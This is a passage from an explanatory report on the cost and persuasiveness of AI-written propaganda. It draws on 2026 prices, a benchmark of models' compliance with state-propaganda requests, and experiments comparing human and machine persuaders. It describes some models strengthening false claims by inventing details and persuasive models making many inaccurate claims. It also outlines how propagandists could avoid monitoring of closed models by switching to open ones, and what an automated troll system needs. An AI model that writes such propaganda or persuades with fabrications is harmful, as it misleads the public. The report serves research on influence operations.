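In Musser's simulation, the ceiling for 10 million posts is under $250,000 with the same 90% ratio and usable rates above one half. Without an open model, it is between just under $1 million and about $3.5 million, depending on how good the closed model is. If the open model is at least as reliable as the closed one, the ceiling is zero.

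Setting up an open model also costs money. Researchers matched the performance of GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, by fine-tuning (further training) an existing model for less than $600. Musser finds that the $600 pays for itself after roughly 130,000 outputs if the detection rate on a similarly capable closed model is 0.1%.

Training a model from scratch makes much less sense. It would cost $4.6 million and be cheaper than the fine-tuned model only in campaigns of more than about 410 million outputs. The Chinese government's fabricated posts may reach that number in a year, but they come from many separate offices, none of which would recover the investment on its own.

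### The same calculation at 2026 prices

GPT-4 cost $60 per million output tokens in 2023. OpenAI's November 2026 price list, *Flagship models*, lists the much stronger GPT-6.2 Astra at $40. Small models have become far cheaper. OpenAI charged 50 cents for GPT-6 Luna in September 2026, and Mistral AI's *Pricing* lists the open-weight Ministral 14B at 20 cents.

A current usable rate is harder to find. The nearest thing to one comes from *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether 17 language models would write social media posts supporting claims from media linked to the Russian, Chinese and Iranian states. Each request came in four versions, from a bare instruction to one that cast the model as a news influencer. Another model then judged whether each response kept the claim at full strength or made it stronger. The share that did either, called compliance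 in the paper, ranged from 9% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 91% for Ministral 14B.

The table uses compliance as the usable rate and keeps the example's wage of $4, output of 10 posts an hour and α of 5. Musser counted only the tokens a model writes, but a troll also has to give the model instructions, a persona and often a post to answer, so the 2026 rows add 500 input tokens to each 40-token draft. The price for DeepSeek V4 Flash is the off-peak rate in DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*, and the price for GPT-5.6 Luna, after a cut of roughly 80% in July, comes from Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026).

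| | Usable rate | Cost per post with a reviewer | Computing alone, per million usable posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing by hand | | 40 cents | |
| Example with 2023 prices | 80% | 11.3 cents | $12,500 |
| Ministral 14B (open) | 91% | 8.8 cents | $119 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (open) | 67% | 12.0 cents | $205 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (closed) | 49% | 16.3 cents | $301 |

DeepSeek's newer V4.1 Flash is slightly cheaper still. A million drafts would cost about 660 yuan, or roughly $95, at the off-peak prices in TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026).

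Computing now costs about a hundredth of the 1 cent per draft in the 2023 example, but this saves very little for a team with a reviewer. If the usable rate stays at 80%, the cost of a post falls only from 11.3 to 10 cents, because 8 of the 9 cents spent on each draft were wages. Setting the computing cost to zero in Musser's averages lowers the break-even usable rate from 0.25 to 0.20 and raises the saving on 10 million posts from about $3.1 million to $3.2 million. Cheaper computing has therefore barely changed the 2023 result, and further price cuts will hardly change it either.

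The savings matter much more to a campaign without a reviewer. A million posts that would cost $400,000 to write by hand now cost between $100 and $300 to generate. Someone who ran the model on their own computer at ten times Mistral AI's price would still pay only about $1,200. Computing becomes a serious expense only if the propagandist picks a top model and lets it reason at length, since providers also charge for the reasoning text. A thousand tokens of reasoning by GPT-6.2 Astra cost 4 cents, half of what the reviewer costs per draft, and a forum comment hardly needs that much reasoning.

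Compliance is only a rough substitute for the usable rate, because a compliant post can still be dull or in the wrong tone for its audience. The Ministral models also made the claim more harmful in 62% to 67% of their responses, for example by inventing details. In an earlier run, Ministral 8B added a phrase about "turning deadly pathogens into weapons" that was not in the original. Some propagandists would welcome this, but one who needed the claim exactly as given could use only 21% to 29% of the drafts, which is close to the break-even point.

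The formula overstates the cost of refusals. The Claude models complied 9% to 13% of the time, which by the formula would put the price of a post at 61 cents or more and make a human writer cheaper. But software could discard most refusals before the reviewer saw them, so they would use some computing and add almost nothing to wages. In practice, the propagandist would use another model.

The usable rate also depends on what the propagandist wants to say. In two control tests by Quelle and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of prompts about harmless political facts and 18% of prompts about well-documented claims critical of China. Ministral 14B complied with 98% of the prompts critical of China. A campaign against the Chinese government would therefore do badly with DeepSeek V4 Flash but could use Ministral 14B. All the prompts were in English, and the researchers think compliance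 is probably higher in other languages.

These results suggest that monitoring closed models can add even less to a propagandist's costs than it seemed in 2023. Several open models complied more often than any of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, which complied 45% to 54% of the time. If compliance were all that mattered, propagandists would already prefer an open model, and monitoring the closed ones would cost them nothing. But a closed model might still be worth some trouble if it wrote noticeably better posts.

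The formula treats every usable post as equally good, so it leaves out that possibility. Musser thinks this assumption understates the advantage of switching to a machine, because human trolls repeat themselves and translate idioms badly. It would overstate the advantage if readers found the machine's posts less convincing.

### How much of the budget is writing

A language model can save a propagandist at most what the writing used to cost. At 44 cents each, 10 million human-written posts cost $4.4 million, and a team that uses a model with a person reviewing its output saves roughly $3.2 million of that. How much the saving matters depends on the operation's other costs.

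Musser puts the IRA's budget for 2014 at about $10 million, half of it set aside for cash payments. If all the cash went to people who wrote posts, and the IRA cut that cost by 70%, it would save $3.5 million a year, or 35% of its budget. This is an upper limit, since the staff also included managers. An estimate based on the number of posts is much lower. Twitter's archive contains about 10 million tweets from the IRA and some Iranian accounts combined, so the IRA would have saved at most about $3 million on its share of them over several years. The IRA also posted on forums, blogs and Facebook, so the true saving is probably between these two estimates.

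For larger programmes, the saving is a smaller share of the budget. Public contracts show that states paid private firms at least $60 million for influence operations between January 2019 and November 2020, according to research cited by Musser. A saving of $3 million would be 5% of that. Leaked documents cited by Quelle and colleagues suggest that Russia's digital influence work costs hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The full $4.4 million cost of writing 10 million posts would be about 2% of such a budget at most, although the share would rise if the programme posted much more. Musser also points out that maintaining a large network of fake accounts often costs more than writing the posts.

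A private firm with a fixed-price contract keeps whatever it doesn't spend on writers, but some propagandists have little reason to save even this much. The Chinese officials who post for their government seem to get no extra pay for it, so replacing them would free their time without saving money. Musser speculates that a department which gains status from its headcount might avoid the technology. Deepfakes (fabricated images and videos made with AI) remained a minor part of Russia's operations for years after the tools existed, although analysts had predicted in 2018 that Russia would release a wave of them. Propagandists may stay with a method that works well enough, and ease of use may matter more to them than price.

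### Existing farms and newcomers

An existing troll farm can use the saving to cut staff or to post more. Burkhard's department of 20 people had to produce 2,700 comments per shift. With an α of 5 and Ministral 14B's rate of 91%, each employee could do the work of about four and a half, so five people could meet the same quota. If the company dismissed the other 15, the marginal harm would be zero unless the machine's comments worked better than the employees' own. If it kept all 20, they could post about 12,000 comments per shift, though many of these would compete for the same readers.

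The calculation is different for someone who has no troll farm. Musser compares costs for an established propaganda outlet, which has already paid to recruit staff and set up accounts, so the $3 million figure can't be used to estimate how many new groups or individuals will start. Newcomers could add more harm than existing farms do by saving money, because newcomers would produce so little propaganda without machines.

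A lone activist who checks every draft still can't match the output of Burkhard's department. At that department's pace, one person with the model's help could write about 610 comments in a shift, so matching the department's 2,700 would take more than four shifts. The activist can keep up only by posting drafts unread, and then the 2,700 comments cost 32 cents in computing. Whether one person can replace a troll farm therefore depends on how good the unread drafts are.

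Olejnik's experiment is the most direct test of this. It used four small models, including one built into Google's Chrome browser. Each model played eight political personas in 180 discussions from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. Half of the tests had the model answer the original post, and half had it answer the comment that had changed the poster's mind. The models produced 11,520 replies and never refused. They may have complied more readily than the models in the state-propaganda test because Olejnik asked for opinions in character, while Quelle and colleagues asked for posts promoting specific allegations.

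The replies matched their personas well, with median scores between 4.1 and 4.3 out of 5. These scores are somewhat uncertain because one of the four models graded all the replies, including its own. The replies were worse at meeting the target length of about 300 characters. Only 3% to 25% of direct replies, depending on the model, came within 20% of it, compared with 20% to 59% of replies to a counter-argument. A believable troll has to stay in character, but the experiment cannot show how many of the replies a human supervisor would have approved.

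According to Olejnik, a working system needs a model that can stay in character, instructions for each persona, a memory of what the persona has already said, rules for when to post, and software that connects the system to the platforms and hides the operator. In this view, the models are good enough, and the remaining difficulty is putting the parts together, a step the experiment didn't include.

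Money was not much of a barrier for a small campaign. At Cyber Front Z's rates, 1,000 comments cost between $110 and $150. It was harder to find willing writers, supervise them and trust them to keep quiet. Much of what outsiders know about the IRA comes from employees who talked. A person working alone with a downloaded model needs no employees, and no AI company sees the prompts. These advantages may matter more to newcomers than the lower price, though they still have to start with accounts that nobody follows.

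## Whether one machine-written text persuades more than one written by a person

Musser's cost model assumes that a usable machine-written post is as useful to the propagandist as one written by a troll. Researchers can test that assumption by showing people both kinds of text and measuring how much each changes their minds.

### How the experiments work

Researchers usually assign participants at random to one of three groups. One group reads a text by a person, another reads a model's text on the same subject, and the control group reads nothing or something unrelated. All participants then say how much they agree with the claim that both texts argue for. Because assignment is random, the groups should start with similar opinions, so a final difference too large to be chance must come from what they read.

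Suppose 30% of the control group agrees with the thesis, compared with 40% of those who read the human-written text and 38% of those who read the machine-written one. The texts then raise agreement by 10 and 8 points. The 2-point difference between them takes far more participants to detect than either effect, because halving a difference roughly quadruples the number needed. A small study that reports no significant difference may therefore have missed a real one.

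Asking people how persuasive a text seems is quicker than measuring its effect, but they can admire an argument without changing their minds, or rate a text highly because they already agreed with it. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) measured both ratings and behaviour. Participants saw six tweet-length appeals for cancer charities and could divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. Posts by GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from 2025, received 14.2% of the bonus on average, against 12.7% for posts by students trained in behavioural science. In a second experiment, where the human posts came from ordinary Americans competing for a prize for the best appeals, the figures were 13.3% and 10.5%.

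The model's posts also received higher ratings, and the gap was wider than for donations. Whether a person or a model had written the post accounted for about 2% of the variation in ratings and only 0.2% of the variation in donations. Ratings and donations were loosely related, with correlations of 0.34 and 0.38, where 1 would be a perfect match. Even the donations may overstate the model's advantage, because a cent given to one charity could not go to another. They show which appeals people preferred side by side, and a charity that switched to machine-written appeals might gain less than the difference in donations suggests.

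Software that looks for rhetorical tricks is an even poorer measure of persuasion. In *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) asked GPT-4o to write propaganda, and their classifier labelled 99% of the articles propaganda. The model can evidently imitate the style, but the researchers did not measure whether the articles changed readers' opinions.

### Real propaganda against GPT-3

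In December 2021, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues compared text written by GPT-3 with propaganda from real campaigns (*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, 2024). They used six English articles of 151 to 308 words that journalists or researchers had traced to covert, probably state-aligned operations from Russia or Iran. One article claimed that most US drone strikes in the Middle East had targeted civilians, and another claimed that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US–Mexico border wall.

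For each topic, the researchers gave GPT-3 one or two sentences containing the original article's main point, plus three propaganda articles on other subjects as style examples. They kept three outputs per topic and discarded others only for being too short or too long. Each of the 8,221 American respondents judged four of the six theses without reading anything, as the control, and then read articles on the other two. The last column below is each rise divided by the rise for the original propaganda.

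| What respondents read | Agreed with the thesis | Rise over control | Relative effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control) | 24.4% | | |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% | 23.0 points | 1 |
| GPT-3, all outputs | 43.5% | 19.1 points | 0.83 |
| GPT-3, without outputs that missed the point | 45.6% | 21.2 points | 0.92 |
| GPT-3, edited prompts | 46.4% | 22.0 points | 0.96 |
| GPT-3, edited prompts and best of three | 52.7% | 28.3 points | 1.23 |

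On its own, GPT-3 was about a sixth less effective than the propagandists. With a model this weak, the tenfold increase in posts in the earlier example would have reduced the total harm by about 9%.

A little human help, either screening the outputs or editing the prompts, closed most of the gap with the originals, and the remaining difference was no longer statistically significant. For the screening, one person read the 18 outputs and removed two that never made the claim. By that loose standard, 89% were usable, far above the 25% at which Musser's human-machine team breaks even on average. For the edited prompts, the researchers replaced the excerpt with a plainly worded thesis and corrected the English of the example articles.

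The 52.7% is the score for the best of the three machine outputs, which the researchers identified from the survey's own results, so it probably owes something to luck. If the readings were spread evenly over the originals and both sets of machine articles, about 390 people read each one, and the best scorer of three equally good articles would look about 2 points better than it is. Subtracting 2 points still leaves the machine ahead of the originals. However, this compares the best of three machine articles with a single human one, and a troll farm could also order three articles and publish the best. The machine's advantage here is that extra drafts cost almost nothing. To use it fully, a propagandist would need a way to find out which draft works, such as counting clicks.

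The design may also have favoured GPT-3 because the researchers decided what each original was trying to say, gave that point to the model, and then asked readers about the same point. If they misread an original, it would have scored worse because it was arguing something else. As a check, Goldstein and colleagues asked readers whether the articles seemed trustworthy and well written, and GPT-3 did at least as well as the propagandists. The propagandists set a low standard, since only 38.7% of readers found the originals trustworthy.

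A rise of 23 points is very large for one short article. Most respondents had probably never considered Saudi funding for the wall, and they answered right after reading a text that many people would have scrolled past. These conditions help human-written and machine-written texts alike, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the size of either effect. Propagandists can now use much stronger models than GPT-3.

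### Pooled studies and larger models

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined seven studies with 17,422 participants, including the one on propaganda. Because the studies used different scales, they converted each result to Hedges' g, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical answer lies from the average. The pooled result was g = 0.02 in favour of machine-written text. If answers on a 100-point scale typically lie 25 points from the average, that is a gap of half a point. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.048 to 0.093, which on the same scale is from about 1 point in favour of human-written text to about 2 points in favour of machine-written text.

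The results behind the average vary widely. About 76% of the variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance, so models probably did better than people in some settings and worse in others. Twelve results are too few to identify those settings. When Hölbling and colleagues considered several explanations at once, single messages came out much weaker than conversations, but GPT-3 also came out more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe. They warn that this analysis may be fitting noise.

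The evidence on single texts is more limited than the headline finding suggests. Three of the seven studies tested live conversation. The other four used GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and one of them measured only how effective the messages seemed. The search for studies ended in May 2025.

Increasing a model's size alone seems to make its messages more persuasive by smaller and smaller amounts. In spring 2024, for *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 24 models write 720 messages of about 200 words on ten American policy issues. The models ranged from 70 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the strongest commercial systems of the time. The sample of 25,982 American adults included people who read these messages, people who read human-written ones, and a control group.

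A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points. The results for different sizes followed this pattern:

- On a simple trend line, a tenfold increase in size added about 2.9 points.
- The curve that fitted best flattened at the top. It predicts that a model ten times larger than the assumed size of the strongest ones would gain less than 1 point, and a model a hundred times larger 1.25 points.
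- Qwen1.5-7B, which is small enough to run on a home computer, was about as persuasive as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus.
- No model was significantly more persuasive than the human messages, which an earlier study had already found to work.

The likely reason is that the small models often failed at the basic task. The researchers scored each message on whether it was legible, stayed on topic and argued for the right side. Once they adjusted for this score, size no longer predicted persuasion, and the strongest models already had the maximum score. The analysis was exploratory, so some other difference between large and small models could explain the result. Another curve, which fitted the data less well, would allow further gains of perhaps 5 points.

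If small models write posts that persuade about as well as those from larger models, a propagandist has little reason to put up with monitoring on a closed model and can use a small open-weight one instead. Olejnik's small models, which run on ordinary hardware, would then also look more useful to a lone activist.

Training can make a model more persuasive even when greater size does not. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), a model trained on conspiracy content shifted attitudes by 0.103 on the study's scale. A version trained further on persuasive text shifted them by 0.178, or 73% more. Texts by an ordinary GPT-4 shifted them by 0.055, no better than a neutral text. This suggests that someone willing to retrain an open model could exceed the persuasive limit of general-purpose models, though the comparison does not show how the retrained model would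 do against a good human writer.

### Ordinary writers and newer models

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that models persuade at least as well as non-experts and can match experts at writing static text. A large experiment reported in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) is consistent with the finding about non-experts. British adults wrote a paragraph explaining their view on a political question. A model then wrote a second paragraph from the same person's rating, bullet points or own text, and the person could edit it. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 and ChatGPT-4o, all available by mid-2025.

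When 7,996 other people read these paragraphs, the machine-assisted ones moved their opinions 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale. The advantage was 2.87 points where the model had greatly changed the impression the writer made, but disappeared where the change was small. Readers found the assisted paragraphs much more informative, as well as clearer and more confident. The models helped the weakest writers most. People whose own paragraphs had seemed unusually unsure gained 18 points in apparent confidence, while those who had already seemed very sure gained fewer than 3.

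An extra 1.41 points would raise the effect per reading by roughly a quarter if the human paragraphs worked about as well as the average message in the American experiment. But these writers were only explaining what they thought, and weren't paid to persuade anyone. The models beat casual writers and tied with messages that researchers had selected because they worked. A troll who has to produce 135 comments in a shift is probably closer to the casual writer, so a farm that switches to a model may become a little more persuasive as well as saving money.

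A short post may leave less room for improvement than other formats. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI beat champion debaters in live conversation but only tied with them when it had to write as briefly and slowly as they did. Its advantage seems to come from supplying more information, and a 200-character comment can't hold much. None of these human-machine comparisons on static text used a model from late 2026. The flat curve suggests that newer models would gain little just by being larger, but better training might still make them more persuasive.

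### One message in many wordings

Propagandists usually repeat a message rather than rely on a single post, and people tend to believe a statement more readily after seeing it several times. A language model can reword every copy, so the repetition looks like many people agreeing. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* (Dash, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this works better than copypasta, where the same text is posted over and over.

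Researchers collected real copypasta from two American campaigns. #StopTheSteal claimed that the 2020 election had been stolen, and #Plandemic spread conspiracy theories about COVID-19. They then used ChatGPT to paraphrase the posts, which made the vocabulary 44% more varied while keeping most of the meaning. In the experiment, 1,200 Americans saw copypasta, paraphrases or unrelated posts. In the copypasta and paraphrase groups, seven of every ten posts repeated the campaign's message.

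Neither copypasta nor paraphrases significantly increased belief in the false claims across all participants, and the two did not differ significantly from each other. Paraphrases did make people think that more of the public shared the belief, compared with the control group. Copypasta had a smaller effect that was not significant, but the difference between the two was far from significant, so this result does not show that paraphrasing works better. The clearest result was that people who had seen copypasta were less willing to share one of the posts than the control group was, while people who had seen paraphrases were about as willing as the control group. Even here, the direct comparison between paraphrases and copypasta fell just short of significance.

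The experiment tested repetition under unfavorable conditions. Both campaigns were years old, most participants firmly disbelieved the claims, and everyone saw all the posts in one sitting. In an unplanned analysis, Dash and colleagues found that paraphrases raised belief in the exact claims more among Republicans than among Democrats, but the result was barely statistically significant.

The IRA's trolls already reworded messages by hand, so a model adds something new mainly for operations that lacked the resources to do more than copy and paste. Judging by these results, rewording has little effect on what readers believe. It might have more effect on what they share or how long the posts stay up.

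### Whether a label weakens the text

In one experiment, telling readers that a machine had written a message did not make them discount it, so disclosure gave them no defence. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy such as importing prescription drugs or paying college athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved opinion by 9.7 points on average. The AI label made a difference of 0.1 points compared with no label, and the confidence interval rules out a difference of more than about 2 points in either direction. Of those who saw a label, 92% believed it, so ignored labels don't explain the result.

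The researchers had chosen issues on which few people hold firm views, and calling the model an expert may have made the label reassuring. A blunter label on a more divisive post might have a larger effect. Labels can also change what people say about a text without changing how much it influences them. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), for example, reports that labels lowered accuracy ratings but had limited effects otherwise.

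Knowing a message's purpose seems to weaken its effect more than knowing that a machine wrote it. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested a chatbot that argued for a policy. Its persuasive effect stayed at about 13 points when it carried a prominent AI label, but fell to 6.3 when people saw its instructions, which included an order to hide its goal. The experiment ran in the week before the European Union began requiring chatbots to identify themselves, on 2 August 2026.

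Covert operations will not label their own posts, so a platform would have to detect the posts and label them. Even then, labeling a post only as AI-written would probably leave most of its persuasive effect intact. A warning that the post is part of a covert campaign might reduce that effect more, but the same warning would apply equally to a post written by a paid troll.

### When equal quality still adds harm

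The evidence suggests that a single text written by a model is about as persuasive as one by a competent human writer, and modestly more persuasive than one by a casual writer. If a model only matches the writers it replaces, it adds harm only if the operation uses it to show real readers more text. This probably applies to the Serbian and Filipino campaigns, whose writers already wrote fluently for people in their own country.

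A machine-written text may persuade more than a human one when the human one is badly written, as many of the IRA's early comments in English were. In the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, models that often failed to write legible, on-topic messages persuaded nobody, and the same may be true of people who write that badly. If, to use invented figures, a garbled comment persuades one reader in a thousand and a fluent one persuades five, replacing the garbled comments with fluent ones would make the harm five times as large with the same number of posts and readers.

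Small mistakes probably matter much less. The Russian and Iranian articles compared with GPT-3's output contained typos and grammatical errors, and only 52.4% of readers thought them well written, yet they persuaded slightly better than the unedited machine text. Polished English may still help a troll pass for a local. In the British experiment, the odds that readers took the author for a native speaker were about four times as high when the paragraph was machine-assisted. But a text that people can follow already seems to achieve most of the persuasion that a polished one would, so operations whose writers could not produce such text should gain the most. The success of @TEN_GOP showed that by 2016 the IRA, at least at its best, was no longer one of them.

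## Tailored messages and live conversation

Tailored messages and private conversations take too much labour for troll farms to produce in bulk, so nearly all the harm a language model does with them is new. The amount of harm depends on whether they persuade people and on who is willing to take part.

### Tailoring a message to its reader

Tailoring means finding out what a person is like and writing a version that suits them. Software could already estimate personality from Facebook likes or card spending, but people still had to write the messages. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven experiments, with 1,788 people in total, that tested whether OpenAI's models could do the writing. In the first experiments, participants compared two iPhone adverts, for example one written for extraverts and one for introverts,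 and said which was more effective. Extraverts tended to favour the extravert advert, and the researchers found similar matches for two of the three other traits they tested.

The evidence was weaker in a stricter test, in which each of 320 participants saw only one version of a phone advert and one version of a political speech. Participants still gave higher ratings to texts that matched their own outlook, but the match had no significant effect on how much they said they would pay for the phone or donate to the politician.

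Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, had models rewrite real British political adverts for people high or low in the personality trait of openness to experience. Readers rated ChatGPT's versions as slightly more persuasive when they matched the reader's own level of openness. This effect was less than half the size of the effect for original adverts that happened to match, and GPT-3's versions had no significant effect. The researchers calculate that matching would persuade an extra 2,490 people out of every 100,000. However, they count anyone whose rating passes the middle of the scale as persuaded, so the figure is the number of extra people who would call the advert persuasive.

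In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) measured agreement. Their 8,587 American participants gave ten facts about themselves, such as age, religion, occupation and party. GPT-4 then wrote a message of about 200 words on one of four issues while the participant waited. Some messages used up to nine of the reader's attributes, some used deliberately wrong attributes, and some used none.

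| Message | Rise in agreement over control |
|---|---|
| Written to persuade anyone | 6.20 points |
| Tailored to the reader's real attributes | 4.83 points |
| Tailored to wrong attributes | 3.12 points |

The general message did best overall, although its lead over the correctly tailored one could be due to chance. On sanctions against China, the lead was large, at 11.94 points to 7.29. Giving GPT-4 more attributes to tailor to did not help significantly either.

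The table may also explain why the other studies found a gain. Most of their experiments compared a message that suited the reader with one written for a different kind of person. In the table, tailored messages also do better than mismatched ones, by 4.83 points to 3.12, though the difference is not statistically significant. The gain disappears when the alternative is a good general message, which a propagandist can always use. Matz and colleagues compared personalised adverts with generic ones in their last experiment and count the result as further support, but those adverts were for trainers and a weekend in Rome, not for political views.

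The studies also used different traits. Teeny and Matz argued in a published letter that basic demographics were too crude for tailoring messages and that psychological traits would work better. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts answered that demographics are what real campaigns have, and that they strongly shape political views. They agreed that testing one model with one style of prompt could not show that tailoring never works.

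Later evidence supports a small gain. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They gave models much richer material, including each participant's own explanation of their view. Personalisation added 0.43 points to an average effect of 9.4, and no personalisation method they tried added more than 1 point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for customised messages on controversial American issues. Researchers haven't settled the question, and *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) lists studies on both sides.

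Warnings may not remove whatever advantage tailored messages have. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) showed people pop-ups warning them about personality-targeted political adverts, but the adverts still had a persuasive advantage.

A gain of 0.43 points would raise the effect per reading by about 5%. Long before language models, trolls could tailor messages to whole groups by choosing a persona, and each persona needed only one writer. Judging by these experiments, tailoring messages to individuals improves on that very little.

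### What a conversation adds to a text

Conversation has a larger effect. In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues, 707 in all, with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of an assigned position. Participants rated their agreement out of 100 before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. The results can be used to compare a model's conversation with a 200-word message by the same model, but not to compare models with people, because no human persuaders took part.

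In the British experiments, GPT-4o moved opinion 2.94 points (41%) further in conversation than with a written message, and GPT-4.5 moved it 3.60 points (52%) further. For both models, the message moved opinion by about 7 points and the conversation by about 10. Pooled studies of earlier experiments had also suggested that conversation persuades more. Argyle and colleagues found no clear gain from interaction, but the British experiments were by far the largest on the subject when they were published.

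Models were most persuasive when told to use facts and evidence. They moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Instructions to tell stories or appeal to the listener's morals had less effect. Across the different instructions, each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

More claims also meant more false ones. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims, mostly with software that they validated against professional fact-checkers, and rated 81% accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to concentrate on facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by an estimated 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate.

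The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of the persuasion rather than its cause. When the researchers told a model to make things up, it became no more persuasive. But listeners are poor at detecting false claims. In the June 2026 experiments, which set models against expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and whether the listener thought they had heard lies.

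Special training can make even a small model persuasive. The 2025 team trained a version of GPT-4o to predict which reply would change someone's mind most. At each turn, a second model drafted at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one predicted to persuade most. This raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, from about 6 points to 9, matching an ordinary GPT-4o from 2024. A propagandist could not easily copy this, because the predictor learned from 56,283 conversations with known results. The June 2026 team has kept most of its transcripts private, partly because such material could train persuasive models.

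### Models against human persuaders

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) was the first well-known comparison of machine and human persuaders, and its human persuaders were ordinary people. The study ran 600 written debates of about ten minutes each among 900 participants, on questions such as whether students should wear uniforms. Each participant debated either GPT-4 or another participant, who had no financial reason to win. In half the debates, the opponent saw the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and politics.

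GPT-4 with this information raised the odds of greater agreement by 81% compared with an ordinary human opponent. If 30% of people would have reached a given level of agreement after debating a person, about 44% would have reached it after debating GPT-4 with the information. Without the information, the increase in odds was 22% and could easily have been due to chance. Human opponents gained nothing from seeing the information.

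Salvi and colleagues' *Author Correction* (2026) reports that GPT-4 with personal data was not significantly more persuasive than GPT-4 without it. The original comparison, which many people read as proof that personal data makes a model more persuasive, contained a calculation error. The estimated gain is still large, at 49%, but the uncertainty ranges from a slight loss to more than a doubling of the odds. Much larger samples have since found a gain of less than a point, so the 49% is probably mostly due to chance.

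GPT-4 also had to keep to one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, and its human opponents wrote more. It therefore never had the advantage of presenting more information, which may explain why it did no better than they did without the personal data.

In one study, a language model was more persuasive than people even when the people were paid to persuade. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, recruited 1,242 people for a quiz of ten questions with two possible answers each, and paid quiz takers for correct answers. Most quiz takers chatted with a partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person, who argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The human partners earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they were arguing for.

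Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human partners. When arguing for the right answer, Claude and the humans had similar rates, at 88.6% and 85.1%. When arguing for a wrong answer, their rates were 45.7% and 35.4%. Claude's lead was larger for wrong answers, the task that most resembles disinformation, though nearly everyone agreed with the right answers, which left less room for a lead. Claude's influence faded over successive questions, but the human partners' influence did not.

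For the June 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tried to make the human persuaders as strong as possible. They ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 survey workers to find the best ones. They recruited debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, let them choose the issues and paid them for about eight hours of research. They also hired canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations. The top prize in most groups was £1,000. In the table, the shift is the change in opinion compared with people who had chatted about something neutral.

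| Human persuaders | Number | Base pay per hour | Shift in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 132 | £12 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best of the tournament | 87 | £24 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Debaters after coaching | 43 | £30 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

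The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. The debaters used more facts afterwards, but their results did not improve significantly. Of the people who opposed a position at the start, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

The AI's lead seems to have come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. At human length and speed, it made about 12 and only tied with the coached debaters.

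If trolls persuade about as well as the survey workers, a farm that replaced its staff with a model in private chats could make each chat nearly three times as effective, as long as the other person read the model's long replies.

### From opinions to petitions and donations

A shift on a 100-point scale does no harm by itself, so it matters whether conversation also changes what people do. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this, run in April with 14,779 British adults and eight real petitions on subjects from nuclear disarmament to animal welfare. A model talked to each participant for about seven minutes. Participants counted as signatories only if they then opened a separate website and entered their name and email address.

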